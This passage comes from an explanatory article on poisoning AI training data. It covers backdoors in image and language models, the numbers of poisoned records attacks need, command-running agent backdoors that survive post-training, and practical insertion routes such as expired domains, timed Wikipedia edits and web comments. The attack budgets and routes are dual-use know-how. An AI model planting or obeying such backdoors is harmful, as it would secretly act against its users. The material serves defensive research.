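| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages would probably satisfy a customer. Her chances of noticing something would be better if she checked each kind of sign separately, since the network with the bomb sticker lost 12 points on speed-limit signs. The team also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars were around and took the note down afterwards.)

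The researchers found groups of artificial neurons that became active only when a sticker was present. The false records had trained the network to detect the sticker as well as recognise ordinary signs. This detector partly survived retraining. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A network originally trained without false records scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining.

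*BadNets* is good evidence that one network can hold both behaviours. It is weaker evidence about what someone could do by only adding records, because the attacker ran the entire training process. In some earlier tests on handwritten digits, the team had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, which an outsider can't do. Turner and colleagues later repeated the attack with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. About 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the total, were enough to make it very effective. The number needed for a language model has to be measured separately.

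### When every label is correct

Anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see the mistake, so Turner and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could work if every poisoned image had the right label. This is called *clean-label* poisoning. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which applies the idea to systems that interpret speech, calls poisoning with wrong labels "dirty label".

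In the simple spam filter, an email containing an invented word and correctly labelled "not spam" sets the word's estimate to 0, just as a falsely labelled one would. Neural networks are harder to attack this way. Turner and colleagues added a trigger to correctly labelled images from one class. Even when they did this to 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird without the trigger, so the penalty was small and learning the trigger would have reduced it very little.

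They then made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. To a human eye, every image they inspected still matched its label, but the network could no longer rely on the usual features. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. To check what the network had learned, they removed the trigger from the poisoned images and measured the loss on them throughout training. The loss stayed high, so the network had evidently learned to classify these images by the trigger. Accuracy on clean test images showed no apparent change. Ordinary random flipping and cropping of the training images defeated the original trigger, but the team redesigned it to withstand them.

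Correct labels can also produce a targeted error without a trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. In each of 1,099 trials, they picked one test image and added one poisoned image of the other class to the training data. If the test image was a fish, the poisoned image looked like a dog to a person and was labelled "dog", but the network's internal description of it was close to that of the fish. Learning to call the poisoned image a dog moved the boundary between the classes far enough that the network called the fish a dog too. The attack worked in every trial, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

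That perfect success rate depended on the last layer having 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, which left it room to fit the poisoned image while still fitting all the others. When Shafahi and colleagues allowed every layer to train, on a different network and set of images, a single poisoned image no longer worked. Training changed the earlier layers until they represented the poisoned image like any other member of its class, and the boundary stayed where it was. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

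Shafahi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the network and its parameters. Later attacks required less knowledge. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports success rates above 50% when 1% of the training set consisted of poisoned images designed to work across different models. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first success against networks trained from random parameters, where the attacker has no pretrained model to study beforehand.

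## How many false records an attacker needs

The amount of false data an attacker needs can be measured as a share of the dataset or as a number of records. For a single dataset the two are interchangeable, but they diverge as developers train larger language models on more text. If an attack takes 0.1% of the training data, the attacker must write ten times as many false records for a dataset ten times as large. If it takes 250 records whatever the dataset's size, he needs no more for the larger one. The older theory assumes that an attack takes a share of the data, but the largest experiment on language models found that it takes a fixed number of records.

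### A limit that more data can't raise

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once the share of malicious examples reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

The proof describes two possible worlds in which the learner receives the same records. Suppose a travel agency and a furniture shop both send a lot of email. In one world, people want the agency's messages and consider the shop's spam. In the other, the reverse is true. The builder of a spam filter collects 1,100 messages labelled "wanted", of which the attacker supplied 100.

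| Messages labelled "wanted" | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From other senders | 900 honest | 900 honest |
| From the travel agency | 100 honest | 100 false |
| From the furniture shop | 100 false | 100 honest |

The attacker does the same to the messages labelled "spam", with the two companies swapped. The builder then has identical records in both worlds, so any filter she trains will be wrong about each company in one of them. In that world, the company accounts for 10% of the honest mail in its class, so she can't promise an error rate below 10%. Of the 1,100 records, 100 are false, which is the 9.1% in the formula.

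Collecting ten times as many messages wouldn't help her, because the proportions would stay the same. A better algorithm or a faster computer wouldn't help either. But she could find out which world she was in by asking a few users which company they had signed up with. The proof works only because the learner has no source of knowledge apart from the records.

The theorem assumes a powerful attacker, who knows the truth and can tailor his examples to it, and a learner that must handle any distribution of inputs. It requires only that the set of candidate models contain two that disagree in the way the two worlds do. Below the limit, learning is possible but can require many examples. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that if the malicious share is Δ below the limit, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the quantity called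 VC in Manoj and Blum's formula. Once the first term dominates, halving Δ roughly quadruples the number of examples.

Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate than random ones. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with an earlier result that learners for some problems can tolerate random label errors at rates approaching one half. They also show that the limit can be far lower for a learner that sees examples of only one class. If the rule is a list of required features chosen from 101 possible ones, such a learner can't guarantee 90% accuracy when even 0.1% of its examples are malicious.

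However, the theorem is about the error rate on ordinary inputs. A backdoor need not raise that rate, so a dataset can contain enough false records to create one even when their share is far below the 9.1% limit.

### The lethal dose

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs n clean records to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned records in a dataset of N. The limit holds only up to a constant factor. With 50,000 records, it would be on the order of 100 poisoned records for a task that needs 500 clean ones, and on the order of 1,000 for a task that needs only 50.

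Intuitively, a learner needs to see around n records to learn the task. If N/n of the N records are false, a random sample of n will contain one false record on average, so the learner can't count on getting a sample with none.

A learner that needs fewer records can withstand more false ones because its builder can divide the data among more models and have them vote. Suppose the builder splits the 50,000 records into 100 parts of 500, trains a separate model on each part, and uses the most common answer. Each false record lands in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If 90 models give the right answer and ten agree on a wrong one, an attacker who adds records has to change at least 40 models' answers to tie the vote. If the learner needed only 50 records, the builder could train 1,000 models, and with the same 90% majority the attacker would have to change at least 400.

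Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image as well as the original. On CIFAR-10, augmentation let the individual models reach the same accuracy with about half as many images, and the vote could provably withstand about twice as many poisoned images. On a set of German traffic signs, the models needed between a quarter and a third as many images, and the vote could provably withstand more than three times as many poisoned ones.

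The conjecture remains unproven in general. Wang and colleagues prove it for three simplified problems, including one in which the classes form round clouds of points and one in which the learner has to memorise a separate label for every input. They assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove records as well as add them, but someone who only publishes web pages can't remove other people's pages. They also assume that the learner takes its labels from the data, so if someone swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout the records, its answers must swap too. Their proofs therefore don't cover a learner with outside knowledge of what a cat is.

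In the memorisation problem, n is roughly the number of possible inputs, so N/n is the average number of records about each input. As with the spam filter, then, a dataset twice as large can withstand twice as much poison only if the new records bear on the input under attack. (Wang and colleagues define the lethal dose separately for each input for a related reason. Models learn to recognise a handwritten 1 from fewer examples than an 8 or a 9.)

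N/n is also only an upper limit on how many false records the best defence could withstand. Ordinary training doesn't use voting, and may fail with far fewer.

### 250 documents

Before 2025, researchers testing attacks on pretraining data generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

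The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data. They poisoned each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

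The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts, compared the model's output with its output on prompts without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

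The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

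A possible explanation, based on Manoj and Blum's result for simpler models, is that clean web pages never contain the trigger, so no number of them can contradict what a model learns about it from the false records. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for any dilution of the false records.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the experiment tested widely spaced numbers of poisoned documents. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing the outcome. That is less likely because the backdoors also took hold at similar points in training, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

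The team then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many were in the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, so that putting many examples in one step wastes some of them.

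If an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, the share of false records in the training data probably matters more than their number, because in that case the clean documents contradict the false ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this kind of damage by inserting gibberish or foreign-language text at different rates and measuring perplexity on clean text. A model's sensitivity to a given rate depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

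### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. According to a formula the team fitted to these results, when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach any given success rate, although the team warns that other formulas would fit too.

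The builder's choice of *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made a bigger difference. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

More recent work suggests that clean data does matter, and that it can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a small open model never showed a planted trait after fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone. When the training data also included clean examples written by the original model, the trait's highest rate in each of three runs was between 88% and 98%. Clean sequences of numbers helped the trait take hold, whereas general instructions on their own left the rate at 0%. Part of the explanation may be that training on nearly pure poison was close to unstable in some runs.

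Training on clean data after the poison weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they couldn't explain. In fine-tuning, when they put all the poisoned examples at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

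Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The team imitated safety training by giving the poisoned models questions in German with answers in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia about 2,000 brought it almost to zero. But the experimenters knew that the backdoor produced German. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could only hope that her ordinary post-training covers it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

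### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test with a more dangerous behaviour. They studied *agents*, language models that act on a computer instead of only writing text. The attacker wants the agent to run his chosen command on the user's machine. He can add documents to the pretraining text but doesn't know how the developer will turn the model into an agent.

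The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They used two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that might appear on the target's computer anyway, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant it. The other was a rare string that he would have to place where the agent would read it.

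The team gave the agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger and counted a prompt as a success if at least one try produced the attacker's command.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
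| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues argue for measuring success over 32 attempts because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but the 92.7% figure counts any success within those 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command about half the time.

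With the rare trigger, a single attempt on the 4-billion-parameter model worked 1.8% of the time. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, 32 attempts would have succeeded on roughly 40% of prompts. They succeeded on only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. On the other prompts, an attacker could try many times and still fail.

Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before post-training it was 30.2%, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.

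The usual tests wouldn't have revealed a problem either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On an ordinary test of command-line skills, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command. Without the rare trigger, the prompts used to test the attack led the agents to produce the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

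The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in two styles, and the figures in the table come from the more successful one. With the other style, the 32-attempt success rate was 3.2% for the same amount of poison, the ordinary trigger and a model with 4 billion parameters. A count of false records is therefore of little use without a description of their contents.

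### Comparing the budgets

One tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. The table compares the results for their largest model with those of Souly and colleagues. Most of the smaller amounts were tested in only one training run each.

| Experiment | Behaviour and trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
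|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish, rare trigger | 250 | 420,000 | Successful |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Command, ordinary trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0% in 32 attempts |
| The same | Command, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% in 32 attempts |
| The same | Command, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% in 32 attempts |
| The same | Command, rare trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% in 32 attempts (three runs) |
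| The same | Command, ordinary trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% in 32 attempts (three runs) |

The result for 250 documents doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues used documents that averaged about 200 tokens, compared with about 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so their 250 documents contained roughly an eighth as much text. The closest match by tokens is Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents, where the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. The two experiments also differed in the behaviour, the measure of success and the clean post-training that followed, and they don't show which difference mattered most.

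It isn't clear whether a fixed number of documents gives the same result across model sizes for commands, the more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 documents and the rare trigger at all three sizes, with 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens of text. Success in 32 attempts was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. If only the number of documents mattered, these figures should be close together. However, each comes from a single run, and results at the same setting can vary widely by chance: at the full 0.1% dose, three runs of the middle-sized model ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

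Souly and colleagues established that, for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, a developer can't conclude she is safe just because an attacker probably controls less than a thousandth of a percent of her pretraining text. They say it is still an open question whether complex behaviours need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) criticises people who quote the 250-document figure too freely. Producing gibberish is very different from finding and sending out private data, and the models in the experiment were much smaller than frontier models, the most capable ones. On this view, the result makes poisoning a more plausible threat but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model find and send out private data.

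Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. Hu and colleagues found in their main experiments that they were, given the same clean text and the same amount of poison, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But their largest model has 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after post-training. Perhaps a specific command tied to a specific trigger survives because nothing in post-training contradicts it, while a general preference competes with many other examples. That would fit the spam filter, but it is a guess, and testing it at frontier scale would mean deliberately poisoning a very expensive model.

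## How outsiders get records into training data

In the experiments on pretraining, the researchers put the false documents into the dataset themselves, but an outsider has to get the developer to collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that a vast literature assumes an attacker can change the training data and studies what he could do next. They asked how he would gain that ability. They suspected that neglect of this question helped explain why they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

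An outsider has no access to the developer's systems and no accomplice inside. They can do only what any member of the public can, such as register a website, edit an encyclopedia, comment on a blog or mark an email as spam.

### Addresses that change hands

Some image datasets are too large to hand out. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy give maintainers further reasons not to distribute copies. They publish a list instead:

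(url₁, c₁), (url₂, c₂), …, (url_N, c_N)

Some image datasets are published as lists, in which each entry contains an image's web address and a caption, usually taken from the page where the image appeared. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from these addresses, perhaps years later. The captions stay as they were when the maintainers published the list, but whoever runs the website at an address decides which image a downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this weakness *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the downloader see different things at the same address.

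An attacker can take control of images without breaking into a website, because owners only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and answer requests for the old images. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 set of celebrity faces. Only some of these domains were for sale, so the team worked out which ones offered the most images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%.

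A new dataset is not much safer than an old one. On the day COYO-700M, a dataset of 747 million images, was released, researchers found that an attacker could already buy lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of the images for less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, which was long enough for some of the domains to lapse.

Buying an old address achieves nothing if everybody already has a copy of the images. To find out, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and if at least half of its requests there were for listed images. More than 800 downloads passed this test in six months. (The team answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a false image.)

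The attacker still can't write the captions. If he wants a model to describe a photograph of Bob as "Alice", he needs a record that pairs that photograph with a caption naming Alice. He can create one by choosing an address that once showed Alice, whose caption already contains her name, and putting Bob's photograph there.

Carlini and colleagues tested this idea on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten pictures, they chose a wrong label, found 1,000 entries whose captions contained that label, and replaced the images in those entries with the picture. The original images were all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches images with text, and it gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label, although the 1,000 replacements for each were only 0.00025% of the dataset. When the aim was to make a safety filter reject harmless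 pictures as unsafe, the attack worked about 90% of the time.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. Excluding domains that had lapsed and then returned to their owner, they found one in a dataset of 3.3 million images. A speculator had bought it and was showing an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, they sampled a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. These results are reassuring for the two datasets up to 2022, but they don't cover later downloads or most of the domains in LAION-400M.

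The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Six of the datasets they studied have since published digital fingerprints of their images, which let downloaders detect a swapped image. The check is optional, so it protects only people who use one of those six datasets and turn it on. Three other datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no fingerprints.

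### An encyclopedia copied on schedule

Developers usually train on a downloaded snapshot of Wikipedia, not the live site. Wikipedia's editors undo much vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied into the snapshot before a false statement is removed, the statement stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately timing an edit to exploit this *frontrunning*.

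In 2022, a new snapshot of the English Wikipedia was started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to complete. Articles were copied in a fixed order at a steady pace, so researchers could use the previous snapshot to predict when a given article would be copied. Most of their predictions were right to within about half an hour.

A false edit can still miss the snapshot, either because the attacker makes it too late or because an editor undoes it first. The team estimated the share of false edits that would get through as

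A = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)(1 − lᵢ)

where D is the set of articles, rᵢ is the probability that an editor undoes the edit to article i before the snapshot, and lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who edits earlier runs less risk of being late but gives the editors more time. With the best compromise, A was 6.5%.

The team made no test edits, instead estimating the speed of corrections from 18 months of Wikipedia's records, in which about 32% of corrections took more than an hour. They chose cautious values for the uncertain quantities and assumed only one attempt per article. But they say that limits on editing and bans would probably stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia, so the figure is more useful as a rough indication of the odds for a single article.

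Of 35 other Wikipedias that the team analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the timing of the copy is easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to collect.

A poisoned Wikipedia article matters more for some models than for others. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT in 2018, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset.

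Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, has since changed how it makes the snapshots. In January 2026, its engineers ended the mid-month copies and published a new kind of export (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Wikimedia builds the new exports from an internal table of current pages, which it updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The article-by-article timing that Carlini and colleagues worked out may therefore not apply to the new exports.

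But the engineers kept the old process for one widely used file of current articles and said they had no plan to remove it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, they built the new system to guarantee a level of service and retire the old one. The new system may have made frontrunning harder as a side effect, but nobody appears to have tested whether frontrunning still works.

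### Comments on other people's pages

Both attacks depend on knowing in advance which pages a dataset will contain. Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker neither owns them nor knows which ones a developer will collect. However, many of these pages have a comment section. Victoria Graf and four colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, estimated how often a comment would end up in a training dataset. They split the probability into three parts:

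P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that a randomly chosen web page lets a stranger add text. The second is the chance that the text remains after a program converts the page to plain text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

For the first factor, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages. To avoid affecting real websites, they replaced existing comments in archived copies with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed all the filters.

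The three factors multiply to about 0.13%. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned pages were enough to plant a simple backdoor. To get that many into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 190,000 pages tried |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 4,645 |
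| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts end at a page with no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times, which a program could do easily. But the 3.4% estimate is generous, because it includes comment sections that require an account. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account. If the attacker could use only those, and his success rate on them was the same, he would need to try more than 800,000 pages. Spam protection, which archived pages don't reveal, might also block him on some of these. Graf and colleagues expect that poisoning 250 pages would take between 100,000 and a million attempts, which they consider within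 the reach of automated commenting.

The wording of a comment made little difference to whether it passed the filters. Ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the team doesn't consider significantly different from 5.5%. Having a language model rewrite false comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, brought no significant improvement. The filters are applied to whole pages, so a sentence or two at the bottom probably has little effect on the result.

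The 190,000 figure is an estimate of what it takes to get 250 comments into a dataset, but 250 comments may not be enough for a backdoor. A comment of 37.5 words contains about 50 tokens, so together they would provide only about a thirtieth as much false text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues paraphrased poisoned pages in this way and checked what remained:

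- A false claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.
- Random characters, planted to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2%.
- In examples of a model giving harmful answers after a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger in only 6.7%.

Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but much less against a false claim in fluent English, which a rewriting model would probably keep.

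### Why advertisements fail

Advertisements seem unlikely to carry an outsider's text into training data drawn from Common Crawl, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of websites without their owners' approval. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A browser normally fills them by running code after the page loads, but Common Crawl stores pages without running that code.

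They then opened 10,000 pages with a crawler that did run it. Most of the slots filled up, but about three quarters contained separate embedded pages, which browsers isolate from the main page for security, so the crawler could not read the advertisements as part of the page's text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. It was Google's suggested search topics and stray code.

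Anyone with a website can receive a stranger's advertisement, but a developer who collects the site's text almost certainly won't collect the advertisement with it. Testing whether outsiders can add records by a particular route therefore requires checking that the records reach the dataset.

### From comments to preferences

To test the effect of planted text, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They added short texts to the training data that favoured one carmaker, aircraft manufacturer or vaccine maker over a competitor. They then measured how often a model rated a sentence favouring the attacker's company as more likely than the same sentence with the two names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so between 52% and 55% of the time.

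The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size when the planted texts made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Post-training used only clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour.

| Parameters | Increase before post-training | Increase after post-training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
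| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining shifted the models' preferences by about the same amount at every size, but post-training removed more of the shift from larger models. The fall from 40% to under 15% applies only to this dose. With a hundredth as much poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained 11.2 points before post-training and kept 2.3 of them, about a fifth.

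The style of the planted text also mattered. The figures in the table come from texts laid out as conversations with an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Plain questions and answers without labels, which look more like ordinary comments, had almost the same effect before post-training, but after it the two largest models showed practically no trace of that effect.

These results also suggest that the effect of a planted preference, like that of a simple backdoor, depends on the amount of false text and hardly at all on how much other text surrounds it, although the team didn't design the experiment to test this. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share of poison gave larger models more planted tokens. The smallest model received about 260,000 planted tokens at a dose of 0.01%, and its score rose by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model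 received about 284,000 at a dose of 0.001%, and its score rose by 11.1 points, although it trained on eleven times as much text. At ten times these doses, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

These experiments don't show that a few hundred comments would change what a commercial chatbot recommends. The smallest amount tested was about 26,000 tokens, twice what 250 comments would supply, and it changed the smallest model's results by only 3 points. The experiments also repeated the same 40 short texts for each pair of companies, and a developer who removes duplicates might delete most of the copies. The filters came from a single open dataset, so a company that filters more strictly or discards comments altogether would face a smaller risk.

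### Systems that learn from their users

An attacker can more easily add training data to a system that learns from its users, because the attacker can become a user. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns from people's reports about what is and isn't spam. Elie Bursztein, who led research on abuse at Google, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

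These attackers were aiming at training, since the filter could use their reports as training labels. Bursztein's account is good evidence that people attempt this kind of poisoning against a major service. It doesn't show how much spam got through as a result, and Google had an obvious interest in making the attempts fail.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case, but the role of training is much less clear. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and otherwise abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't explain in technical detail.

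Hostile users got the chatbot Tay to post abuse, but whether they changed its underlying model is unknown. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, which a program can do without learning anything. Some of its other offensive messages weren't simple repetitions. Those might have come from something Tay had learned from earlier conversations, or from the conversation it was having at the time. Tay is therefore weak evidence for data poisoning, although people often describe the incident as users teaching a chatbot to be racist.

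Security products can also pick up false labels from one another. VirusTotal is a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. Antivirus companies also use it to obtain new samples and compare their verdicts. In 2010, Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, described an experiment in which it had created 20 harmless files and deliberately labeled ten of them malicious. Ten days after the files appeared on VirusTotal, products from as many as 14 other companies were also flagging those ten as malicious.

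This experiment shows that a false label can spread from one company to others that never examined the file properly. Those companies may not have trained a model on the label, since an employee or a simple script could have copied it.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, lists a later VirusTotal case in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2020, researchers at McAfee, another antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of *ransomware*, software that locks people's files and demands payment. They traced the rise to a batch of files uploaded within a short time. Somebody had used a program to generate many variants of a single file. Some variants couldn't even run, yet antivirus products still classified them as ransomware. Anyone training on VirusTotal's data could have collected the fake samples along with their labels. Nobody has shown publicly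 that any company did so and ended up with a worse detector.

A system that keeps learning may also be vulnerable to damage that appears only later. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) simulated models that learned new kinds of images in successive rounds. Manipulated images in one round could prevent a model from properly learning the clean images in the next. The experiments used small sets of handwritten digits and simple photographs, so the result suggests a risk in this method of training but doesn't show that any deployed system is vulnerable.

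### The Pravda network

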